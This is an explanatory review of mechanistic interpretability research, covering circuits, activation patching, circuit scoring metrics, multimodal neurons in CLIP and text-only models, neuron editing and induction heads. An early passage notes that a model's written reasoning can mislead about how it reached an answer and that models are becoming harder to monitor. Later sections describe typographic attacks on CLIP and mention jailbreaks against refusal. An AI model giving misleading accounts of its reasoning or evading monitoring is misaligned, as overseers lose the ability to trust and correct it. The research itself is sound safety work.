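# Interpretable components inside language models: evidence from circuits, compiled transformers and multimodal neurons

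## What an internal component is and how a claim about one is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. That behaviour depends on the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers in the field therefore look for parts of a trained network whose job they can state in words, and then test the statement. Such a part may be a single neuron that responds to curved lines, or a group of a few dozen components that together choose the right name to finish a sentence. The researchers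 measure activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input.

Safety researchers want to read a model's activations as well as its outputs because the text it writes, including its reasoning before an answer, can be incomplete or misleading about how it reached that answer. This written reasoning is also becoming a weaker safeguard. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through it as they scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports signs of the same decline in its pre-release tests of models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

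The programme took its present shape in March 2020, when a group at OpenAI published an essay about InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put forward three claims, which they themselves labelled speculative:

- **Features** are the basic units of a neural network. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle, and it corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Often the direction is just one neuron.
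- **Circuits** are what features form when weights connect them, and people can study these too. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining earlier detectors, with wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top.
- **Universality** means that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

"Zoom In" took its format from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839, the last of them badly wrong. It argued that a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also turn out to be wrong. The evidence for its own claims was uneven. A couple of simple detectors had recurred across several image networks, which the essay called anecdotal evidence for universality. If universality is false, circuits still exist, but researchers have to start again with each new model. The claim about features already had a known problem,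 which was that some neurons are polysemantic. One in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The essay attributed this to superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons.

### The parts of a transformer

Most later work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues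 (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer *i* is

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(i) that of its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Because layers only ever add, information stays in the stream until some later part cancels it by adding its negative.

An attention head moves information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model on which much of this research rests, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. What a head adds at position *i* is

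W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

Here x_j is the residual stream at position *j*, the matrix W_V selects the information the head takes from that position, A_ij is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*, and W_O determines how the result enters the stream at *i*. Researchers can therefore study which positions a head attends to separately from what it copies from them. A model without heads could predict only from the current token, so it could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" but little beyond such pairs.

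The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the stream into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and compresses the result back to the stream's size. Each number in the longer list, measured after the nonlinear function, is the activation of one MLP neuron. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, we have some reason to treat a neuron as a natural unit. We don't have this reason for the residual stream's dimensions, since Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

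After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each head and each MLP adds its own amount to every logit, if we set aside a rescaling step just before the end. "Component" can therefore mean a head, a neuron or a whole MLP layer, and some researchers also include features that a second network has learned to extract.

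### Three things one might claim about a component

Suppose a component in the middle of a chat model is active whenever the model refuses a harmful request. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to distinguish claims that researchers often treat as the same.

The weakest claim is that the component's activity correlates with refusal. To test it, researchers collect prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, record the component's activation on each, and check whether the activation predicts refusal on held-out prompts. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Success shows that refusal can be predicted from this layer's activations, but not whether the model uses that information. For example, an earlier layer might register that the topic is weapons, and this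 could cause both the refusal and the component's activity without either affecting the other.

A stronger claim, that changing the component changes the behaviour, cannot be tested by observation alone. One has to set the activation to a different value in the middle of a run, let the rest of the network compute as usual, and compare the rate of refusal with the ordinary rate. If the rate changes, the component has a causal effect on refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues insist on that qualification because the result does not establish that the component is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist against a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals.

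Someone who claims to know a component's full role is saying what activates it, how it affects later parts of the network, and that it does nothing else important. No single experiment can establish all of this. Sharkey and colleagues judge a description by how well it predicts the component's activation on new inputs, the effect of removing it, and odd failures that nobody has yet noticed. They also suggest building a replacement for the component by hand, and trying the interpretation method on a network whose workings are already known. They think the field has too often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and Joshi and colleagues give an example. Researchers commonly label a feature with a short description and check that it predicts when the feature is active on new text. This evidence is correlational, but the label reads as a statement of what the feature represents in the model, and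 such descriptions can score well even on random structure.

*Zoom In* shows what a serious attempt at a full account looks like. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves:

1. Images optimised to excite the neurons turn out to contain curves.
2. The photographs that excite them most contain curves at the expected angle.
3. Artificial curves excite them, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly.
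4. When one rotates a photograph, one neuron falls silent as its neighbour for the next angle becomes active.
5. The incoming weights spell out a method for detecting curves.
6. The later neurons that draw on them detect circles, spirals and other things with curves in them.
7. Weights set by hand according to this understanding behave much like the originals.

Even so, according to the essay, the neurons might still occasionally respond to something else. None of the seven involves switching the neurons off to see how the network's final answer changes, so the list is stronger evidence of what the neurons detect than of how much the classification of a photograph depends on them.

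### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest way to intervene on a component is ablation, which replaces its activation with a fixed value. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that using zero as this value gave noisy results. Zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may depend on the component's usual level of activation. The researchers instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts. This removes what varies from prompt to prompt and keeps what is constant. For example, if a head's output carries a particular name, mean ablation removes which name it was but keeps the fact that it was a name. The choice of reference prompts therefore determines what the ablation removes.

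Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the parts that deal with the landmark, one first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. Then one runs it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites one activation, for instance the output of a single MLP layer, with the saved one. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that output carried information about the landmark. One repeats this for each layer in turn. For a metric m and an activation a, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect as

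m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

that is, the score on the original prompt when a takes its value from the other prompt, minus the ordinary score.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the experiment traces only the landmark. If the source were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the experiment would trace the prompt's language instead. The method therefore misses whatever the two runs share. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's, for example, will not find the part of the model that determines that the answer must be a country.

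The direction of copying also matters. Suppose the clean prompt produces the behaviour of interest and a corrupted version does not. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. The two tests can give opposite results. When a behaviour needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. When either A or B is enough, as with the backup heads that take over if another head fails, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does not break it. A null result from one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no role. Heimersheim and Nanda also give a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which a head copies "Nobel" to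 the position of "Peace" and a neuron turns the combination into a higher score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, even though the head is necessary, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the head's output.

Both methods need a metric, usually the logit difference, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one, here logit("Rome") − logit("Paris"). Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it partly because it can reveal components that work against the right answer. It is also unaffected by anything that raises the scores of all city names equally, and contributions to it roughly add up. Probabilities are less suitable because, by Heimersheim and Nanda's account, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on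 where it started. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's score and look like an improvement, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

### Scoring a whole circuit

In language models, researchers usually call a set of heads or neurons a circuit when they claim that the set carries out some behaviour, which is a coarser use of the word than in *Zoom In*. To judge the set, they ablate everything outside it, and then, in a separate run, the set itself. Wang and colleagues introduced the criteria of faithfulness and completeness for this purpose. Marks and colleagues expressed them as ratios, and Arora and colleagues use the same form:

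faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The metric m is usually the average logit difference over many prompts. M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with every component under study ablated. m(C) is the metric when only the circuit C works normally, and m(M∖C) is the metric when everything except the circuit does. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

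Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4.0, which means that it assigns the right answer about 55 times the probability of the wrong one. With everything ablated the difference is 0.5, with only the circuit intact it is 3.5, and with only the circuit ablated it is 0.8. The range to explain is 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5. Faithfulness is (3.5 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.86, and completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.09. The circuit recovers most of the behaviour, and little of it remains without the circuit. Subtracting the 0.5 excludes any preference that remains when no component carries information about the particular prompt. Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline when they reported that their circuit achieved 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference of 3.56. On that scale, the circuit in the example would score 88%.

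The two ratios need not add up to 1, and catching some errors requires both. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. Someone who finds only one will measure a faithfulness of 1 and may think the job is finished. But completeness is also 1, because the other circuit can still do the task when the first is removed. If a model instead has two parts that are both required, finding only one gives 0 on both measures, because neither that part nor the rest of the model can do the task alone.

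A circuit can still score well on both measures just by being large, and the whole model, treated as a circuit, gets perfect scores of 1 and 0. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore find 80% of the performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%. Wang and colleagues add a criterion of minimality, under which every component in the circuit must make a difference in at least one test. Their original version of completeness is also stricter than the ratio, which only tests removing the entire circuit. It requires the circuit and the full model to have similar scores after *any* subset of the circuit is removed from both. A circuit of 20 components has more than a million subsets, so in practice researchers can test only a sample of them.

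Some components push against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can score above 1, which means it doesn't match the model. A circuit can also match a model's average performance on a task but approximate it poorly on individual prompts, as in work cited by Sharkey and colleagues. For example, a mean of 3.5 might come from a circuit that scores close to 3.5 on every prompt, or from one that scores 7 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest.

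## Finding out what one neuron responds to: multimodal neurons

A single neuron is the simplest component to study, because its activation at any one position in the input is one number. To find out what that number depends on, researchers run the network on a large dataset and look at the inputs that excite the neuron most. They also synthesise an input that excites it, and label a sample of ordinary inputs from across its whole range of activity. These methods don't show whether the model uses the neuron, so researchers then change its activation or its weights and check what happens to the output.

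Some of the best-known work of this kind is on multimodal neurons, which respond to the same concept in different forms, such as photographs, drawings and written words, or turn visual input into related text. They make a good test case because responses to different forms can help rule out simpler explanations. For example, a neuron that responds only to photographs of spiders might be detecting thin black legs, but that can't explain a response to the word "spider".

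### Top examples and synthesised images

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found multimodal neurons in CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model. CLIP learned from internet data to match images with captions, using a vision side for the images and a language side for the captions. The researchers studied neurons in the vision side, which can respond to a word only if it appears in the image. Neuron 244 in a mid-sized version of CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to an image of the text "spider". By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

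Goh and colleagues compared these neurons with ones recorded in human patients. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues described a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Neuroscientists sometimes call such cells concept cells or concept neurons. Goh and colleagues avoided the term for CLIP because they feared it would encourage people to read too much into the artificial neurons, which also respond, more weakly, to things associated with their main subject. A Barack Obama neuron, for example, is somewhat active for Michelle Obama, and a "morning" neuron for pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues preferred to think of each neuron as marking a topic. The comparison is based on similar responses and gives no evidence that CLIP and the brain produce them in the same way.

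OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the company's own summary of the work, describes two tools for studying a neuron. The first collects the images in a dataset that activate the neuron most. The second, feature visualisation, repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise the neuron's activation. The resulting image can reveal things the researchers were not looking for. One of the first visualisations of a South Africa neuron contained the text "Imbewu", which they then learned was the name of a South African television drama. The researchers also converted English words into images and recorded which words activated each neuron most.

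Feature visualisation has trouble with neurons that respond to several kinds of image, since it tends to blend them into nonsense or to show only one. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a version that steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, text or architecture. They trained a linear probe on the activations of a lower layer to distinguish images of the theme from ordinary photographs, and then maximised

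f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here x is the image, g(x) is the lower layer's activations, f computes the neuron's activation from them, and w is the probe's weights. The first term is the usual objective. In the second, the elementwise product ⊙ multiplies each lower-layer activation by its influence on the neuron, so the probe rewards only signs of the theme that also help to excite the neuron. For instance, optimising images for emotion neurons with the face theme produced smiling, crying or wide-eyed faces. The researchers struggled to get feature visualisation to work on the largest CLIP models and did not know why.

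With these tools the researchers sorted neurons into families. The person neurons include one for Jesus Christ, which responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him and his written name. Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, and to local architecture, clothing, wildlife and faces. Many are also active for the right part of an unlabelled world map. Region neurons make up about 4% of the layer by a fairly conservative count. Dozens of neurons represent emotions. The surprise neuron is active even when most of a face is hidden, and it also responds to "OMG!" Such neurons vary between versions of CLIP. Every version the researchers examined has an Australia neuron, but some have no UK neuron and seem to include the UK in a Europe neuron.

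Goh and colleagues checked 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. They judged another 18% polysemantic but with recognisable parts, and could not interpret the remaining 6%. Even a complete list of interpretable neurons would leave out some of what the model can recognise. CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers reported finding no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination of neurons, such as "California" and "city", that represented it. Most of the people CLIP recognises also have no neuron of their own.

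### Labelling the whole range of activity

The images that activate a neuron most strongly are a small and unusual part of what it responds to. To see the rest, Goh and colleagues divided a neuron's activations, from most negative to most positive, into equal intervals and sampled the same number of images from each. They had to run the model on millions of images to fill the extreme intervals. A person then sorted the sampled images into categories without seeing their activations. From this, they could estimate how likely an image is to belong to a category, given the neuron's activation.

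They did this with about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, the only person for whom they found a neuron in every version of CLIP. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to him. Images with weaker activations included some of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Some images had negative activations, including ones of the rapper Eminem and the video game Fortnite. Pictures about black and gay rights also seemed to have negative activations, but the sample contained only four of them. So the researchers searched the web for "black rights" and "gay rights", took the top ten images for each without looking at their activations, and found values of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations.

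Looking only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly can miss much of what it responds to. A neuron for East Africa activated most strongly for flags, country names and other clear national symbols, which on their own would suggest that it detects East African countries. Medium activations were far more common. In a sample of more than 400 images, those that produced medium activations were mostly of people, and the neuron seemed to respond to their ethnicity. The researchers suggest that ethnicity is weak evidence of a region but present in any picture of a person, while flags are strong evidence but rare. The medium activations matter more than the flags for finding out whether the model treats people differently by ethnicity.

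Labels can be similarly misleading. Goh and colleagues called one neuron the "mental illness" neuron because images of words such as "depression", "therapy" and "psycho" activate it most strongly, but at low and medium activations it represents common negative emotions like sadness. A label also may not describe how the rest of the model uses a neuron. For example, a neuron that responds mainly to jails helps CLIP represent "persecuted", and one that responds mainly to question marks helps it represent "curious".

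Some neurons are hard to describe with a short label. One in CLIP responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their spelling. For language models, Liu, Miao and colleagues argue in *NeuronScope* (2026) that methods which explain a neuron in a single pass struggle when it responds to several distinct concepts. A label that covers all of the concepts may be too vague to predict the neuron's responses, and one that covers only the most obvious concept will miss the others. Researchers disagree about how often such mixtures are arbitrary. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that most consist of related concepts that developed from one original function.

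The labelled samples show what share of the images at a given activation depict Trump, but not what share of all Trump images activate the neuron. Most images produce activations near zero, so many pictures of him could too without visibly changing the plot. As a partial check, the researchers collected photographs of Trump and ten other people, mostly politicians, giving speeches, and measured the neuron's response to each person. But an image search may not return a representative set of pictures. The categories also depended largely on the judgement of Nick Cammarata, who later wrote the 2026 essay. Goh and colleagues report that he labelled more than 1,500 images for these plots.

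### Written words that override the picture

If CLIP recognises a concept through neurons that also respond to its name, writing that name on a different object should make CLIP misclassify the object. Goh and colleagues tested this by sticking handwritten labels on household objects, and the labels often changed the classification. They then wrote a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and counted how often a classifier trained on CLIP's activations output the target class. For a photograph of a chihuahua, the model assigned "Chihuahua" a probability of 17.5%, and after they wrote "pizza" on the photograph, it assigned "pizza" a probability of 83.7%.

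"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes typographic attacks, in which text added to a photograph makes the classifier mislabel it. Some of the words were found by examining what individual neurons respond to. One neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign, and writing "$$$" on the photographs made the classifier label 36.4% of them as piggy banks. Writing "trash", which activates a neuron for waste containers, succeeded 95.4% of the time while changing under 8% of the pixels. Without any added text, the classifier labelled 74.2% of images correctly.

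This is better evidence than a collection of top examples, because the researchers used what they knew about certain neurons to predict an odd failure of the whole model. Sharkey and colleagues count such predictions among the tests of a good description. But the attacks do not isolate any one neuron, because a word written across a photograph changes the activations of many neurons at once, any of which might cause the error. The researchers also found effective words, including "pizza" and "iPod", by trying the names of ImageNet classes without looking at neurons. The results therefore show that written words can dominate CLIP's classifications, and they make it plausible that the multimodal neurons are part of the reason.

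Goh and colleagues intervened directly on some emotion neurons. They first estimated which image neurons contribute to the score for sentences like "I feel bored", and found that CLIP represents boredom roughly as "relaxed" plus "grumpy". To check the estimates, they gave the vision side a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the neuron that contributed most to an emotion, and confirmed that the score for the corresponding word went up. This shows that the neuron can raise the score, but the test is fairly easy because only a little processing separates this layer from the final comparison of image and text, and a blank image contains nothing that might counteract the neuron.

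The study also found associations that could cause harm. One neuron responds to images of words like "terrorism" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". To check that this wasn't a peculiarity of one neuron, the researchers compared activations across the whole layer. Apart from words containing "terror", the word most similar to "terrorist" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52. They call such neurons a warning sign of bias, not proof of it, because any bias depends on how the rest of the model uses them. For example, a neuron that responds to hateful content might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it.

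### Image neurons in a model trained only on text

CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, which favored the development of neurons in its vision side that respond to both. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) looked for similar neurons in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters trained only on text. The paper used an existing system that connects GPT-J to BEIT, an image encoder trained without text. The system's builders had kept GPT-J's weights fixed and trained only one linear layer, a single matrix multiplication, to convert BEIT's output into vectors of the size GPT-J takes as input.

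The encoder divides an image into 196 patches and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. The linear layer turns each vector into a new one of 4,096 numbers, which takes the place of a token in GPT-J's input. Three ordinary tokens, "A picture of", follow the 196 image vectors, and GPT-J continues with a caption. These captions are about as good as those from a version of the system that uses CLIP to process the image. Visual information therefore becomes information about words somewhere between the encoder and the caption.

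The linear layer does not seem to translate images into words, even though it is the only part that learned from images and captions together. Schwettmann and colleagues took 1,000 images and found the five tokens whose vectors were closest to each image vector, then did the same for random vectors. On CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a text fits an image, the tokens for the real vectors scored 19.17 and those for the random ones 19.22. The model's own captions scored 23.62, and nouns from human captions 27.89. Real and random vectors also scored practically the same on a second measure, which compared the tokens with human captions. For a photograph of a snowboarder, the nearest tokens included "nav", "heels" and "vanilla".

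Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the translation into language happens inside GPT-J. The linear layer's output must still contain information about the image, because GPT-J describes the image correctly and has no other access to it. The test shows that this information does not take the form of vectors close to those of the relevant words. GPT-J's early layers might easily extract the content from directions that don't lie near any single token. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand how these vector spaces are organised.

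To find the neurons involved, they gave each one a score for its contribution to the first noun in the caption. The score of neuron k for the noun c at image patch p is

g = Z · ∂y/∂Z

where Z is the neuron's value at that patch, before the nonlinear function, and y is the logit of the noun. The derivative ∂y/∂Z says how fast the logit would rise if Z increased slightly. Multiplying it by Z gives a rough estimate of how much the logit would fall if one set the neuron to zero. For example, if Z is 2 and the logit rises by 0.01 for each unit of Z, the score is 0.02. The estimate assumes that the logit changes at a constant rate all the way down to zero, which it generally does not. Its advantage is speed, because a single backward pass through the network gives the scores of all the neurons. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each, or about 459,000 in total, and ablating them one at a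 time for every image would take far longer.

Schwettmann and colleagues then decoded each high-scoring neuron into words. An active MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. They applied GPT-J's final matrix to this vector, as if it were the stream after the last layer, and listed the ten tokens with the highest probabilities. Neuron 2019 in layer 14, which is active on the parts of images that show horses, decodes to words such as "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". This method skips every layer between the neuron and the output, so it shows which words the neuron would promote directly but not how later layers process its contribution.

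About half of the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each image passed a filter that required at least seven of the ten tokens to be English words of three letters or more. The decoded words fitted the images almost as well as the captions did, with a CLIPScore of 23.43, compared with 21.74 when the researchers paired neurons with the wrong images. These averages use the best-matching neurons for each image, so they are weak evidence about a typical high-scoring neuron, and many high-scoring neurons decode to nothing meaningful. One neuron in layer 9, whose top tokens include "lihood" and "Advertisements", is among the 20 highest scorers for several sample images, including ones whose other neurons decode to tennis, food and rivers. Such a neuron may matter for writing captions in general without representing anything in the picture.

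Two further tests examined whether the neurons respond to particular objects. For 12 object categories, the image regions where the chosen neurons were most active overlapped with the object more than the regions for random neurons from the same layers did. The researchers also picked the neurons that appeared most often for each of ten image classes. These neurons were more active on new images of their own class than on images of the other classes.

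Finally, they ablated the neurons in order of their scores. Removing the top 6,400, about 1.4% of the total, reduced the probability of the original noun by 80% on average, while removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers left it largely unaffected. The captions also changed, sometimes after far fewer removals. After 50, "a man surfing on a wave" became "a man in a kayak on a lake". Another caption, "a dog with a cat", became "a lion and a zebra" after 100 removals and "a tiger" after 3,200. These captions keep the general subject but change the specifics, which suggests that the neurons carry information about what is in the image. Not all the changes followed this pattern, and after 6,400 removals a caption about a decorated cake became "the day".

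The experiment shows that the chosen neurons, as a group, have a large causal effect on the noun, but it is weaker evidence about any single neuron. The highest score in the published examples is only about 0.02, which would change the odds of the noun by roughly 2% at that patch. The comparison with random neurons is also an easy test, because the researchers selected the other neurons for their estimated effect on this noun. A harder test would be to ablate the neurons for "horse" and see whether the model can still name a dog.

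### Editing neurons and comparing ways to choose them

Pan and colleagues applied a different score to LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two models that had been trained to discuss images. In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (2023), they define a neuron's contribution to a token t as

s = o · (w · u)

where o is the neuron's activation at the last position before the model writes t, w is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, and u is the column of the final matrix that produces the logit of t. This requires no gradients. It measures the neuron's direct contribution to the logit and leaves out anything that later layers do with its output.

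The two scores pick out neurons in different parts of the network. Most of the neurons Schwettmann and colleagues found are in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28, while Pan and colleagues found theirs mainly in higher layers. The way the scores are defined probably explains much of this difference. A neuron that acts at an image patch can influence the caption only if a later attention head carries its output to the position where the model is writing, so it needs some layers above it, whereas a neuron at the last position can raise the logit directly. The two scores may therefore pick out different stages of one process, first recognising the object and then choosing the word.

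Pan and colleagues also show why high activity is a poor guide. For a photograph of a church in the snow, the most active neurons in LLaVA at the last position decoded to punctuation, digits and fragments of words, while those with the highest contribution scores decoded to "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". But the result for contribution scores is partly built into the method, because a neuron gets a high score for "church" only if its output vector promotes "church", and decoding that vector will then naturally give "church" or related words. Their finding that the neurons contribute far more to related concepts than to random ones has the same problem, because they defined the related concepts as the tokens that each neuron promotes most.

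Interventions avoid this circularity. When Pan and colleagues added random noise to the output vectors of the top five neurons for one noun, the model either stopped mentioning the object or produced gibberish, while the same noise in five random neurons changed nothing. They then replaced the noise with a deliberate edit, which adds a small vector Δw to a neuron's output vector w and chooses it to minimise

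o · ((w + Δw) · u_source − (w + Δw) · u_target) + β‖Δw‖

Here u_source and u_target belong to the old and new words. The first part makes the neuron promote the new word over the old one, and the penalty β‖Δw‖ keeps the change small so that it disturbs other words less. The edit needs no retraining. After one edit, LLaVA described a white cat asleep in a tree as "a white monkey sleeping in a tree". In another example, an edit based on one photograph replaced "bird" with "cat". The edited model then wrote about a cat when given a different photograph of a bird, and its description of a river without birds stayed the same.

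These examples show that a handful of neurons can determine which noun the model writes, but not that the edit changes what the model recognises in the picture. When the target was "food", InstructBLIP wrote "a white food sleeping in a tree". The word "sleeping" still described the cat, as one would expect if the edited neurons mainly select a word after other parts of the model have identified the animal. The method also works only for single-token words.

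In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), Sato and Takagi tried to select neurons that respond to an object and also affect the model's output of the word for it. They studied MiniGPT-4, which connects an image encoder to the language model Llama 2. They first used image-editing software to remove an object, such as a bear, from a photograph and kept the neurons that had been much more active with the bear present. This excludes neurons that are active for every picture. Some of the remaining neurons might still have no influence on the caption, so they then kept only those with a high value of activation times gradient for the word "bear".

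They compared the result with the same number of neurons chosen by each of the two earlier scores, using 90 images of 30 kinds of object. They added noise to the chosen neurons at the image positions and checked whether the caption still named the object. To test whether the damage was specific to that object, they also checked whether the model could still name other objects in other pictures. The results below are averaged over all objects and noise levels.

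| Neurons chosen by the method of | Where most of them lie | Target object missing from caption | Other objects still named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | earlier layers | 0.746 | 0.374 |
| Pan and colleagues | final layer | 0.372 | 0.735 |
| Sato and Takagi | middle to later layers | 0.771 | 0.696 |

The gradient score alone suppresses the target almost as well as the two-stage method, but it does much more damage to everything else. With the neurons it chose for "bear", the model produced a long string of the letter R. This counts as a success in the third column because the caption doesn't mention a bear, and the problem is visible only in the last column. With the neurons from the two-stage method, the caption described a large, dark-haired man standing on a rocky outcrop. This result is more convincing because the model still described the scene in a fluent sentence,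 with mainly the bear missing.

The comparison is less fair to Pan and colleagues. Their score applies to the last position before the model writes the word, but Sato and Takagi averaged it over the image positions and added the noise there too. Neurons that strongly influence the choice of word at the last position might have little effect in such a test. Sato and Takagi also set the thresholds for their own method by hand for each object, and used only images where removing the object had already removed its name from the caption.

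## Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

Editing multimodal neurons changed which noun a model generated about a picture, but did not show how information about the picture reached the position where the model generates text. Researchers trace such a route by looking for a circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) sets out, step by step, the procedure that most studies of circuits in language models have followed.

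Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it, and a way to measure its strength. For example, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) measured this greater-than behaviour as the total probability of two-digit endings above 17 minus the total probability of the rest. They also wrote corrupted prompts in which the first year ended in 01, which kept the sentence's form but made almost every ending valid.

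The next step is to choose how finely to divide the model. It can be treated as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers. A finer graph can split these into neurons or give each token position its own copy of every component. An edge connects two nodes when the output of one feeds into the other. Because the residual stream holds the sum of all earlier outputs, each component has an edge to every later one. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at the level of heads and MLP layers.

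The search is a series of patching experiments that works backwards from the output. Researchers first replace the activations of individual components with those from the corrupted prompt to find which components directly change the measure. Then they look for earlier components that influence those, and continue until they reach the words of the prompt. They usually need several kinds of corrupted prompt to trace different kinds of information.

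### Induction heads

One of the simplest circuits in a transformer consists of two attention heads in different layers. It continues repeated sequences by raising the probability that B follows A when A B has appeared earlier in the text. For example, if "Dursley" has already appeared, the circuit helps the model continue a later "Durs" with "ley". Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021 in two-layer models without MLPs, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for it in 34 models of various sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

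An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to, and it gives more attention to positions whose keys better match the query. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of B holds a record that A came before it. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second A matches keys that contain a record of A. The head therefore attends to B and copies it, raising its logit. This works for any A and B, even a pair that never occurred in training. The mechanism needs at least two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output.

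Weights are hard to analyse in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, which they call prefix matching, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to.

They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting text better the more of it has come before. They measured this as the difference in loss, or prediction error, between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads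 formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, never improved much on this measure. The models that formed induction heads also became worse at certain predictions, as one would expect if they had begun to copy. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, they did worse on the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

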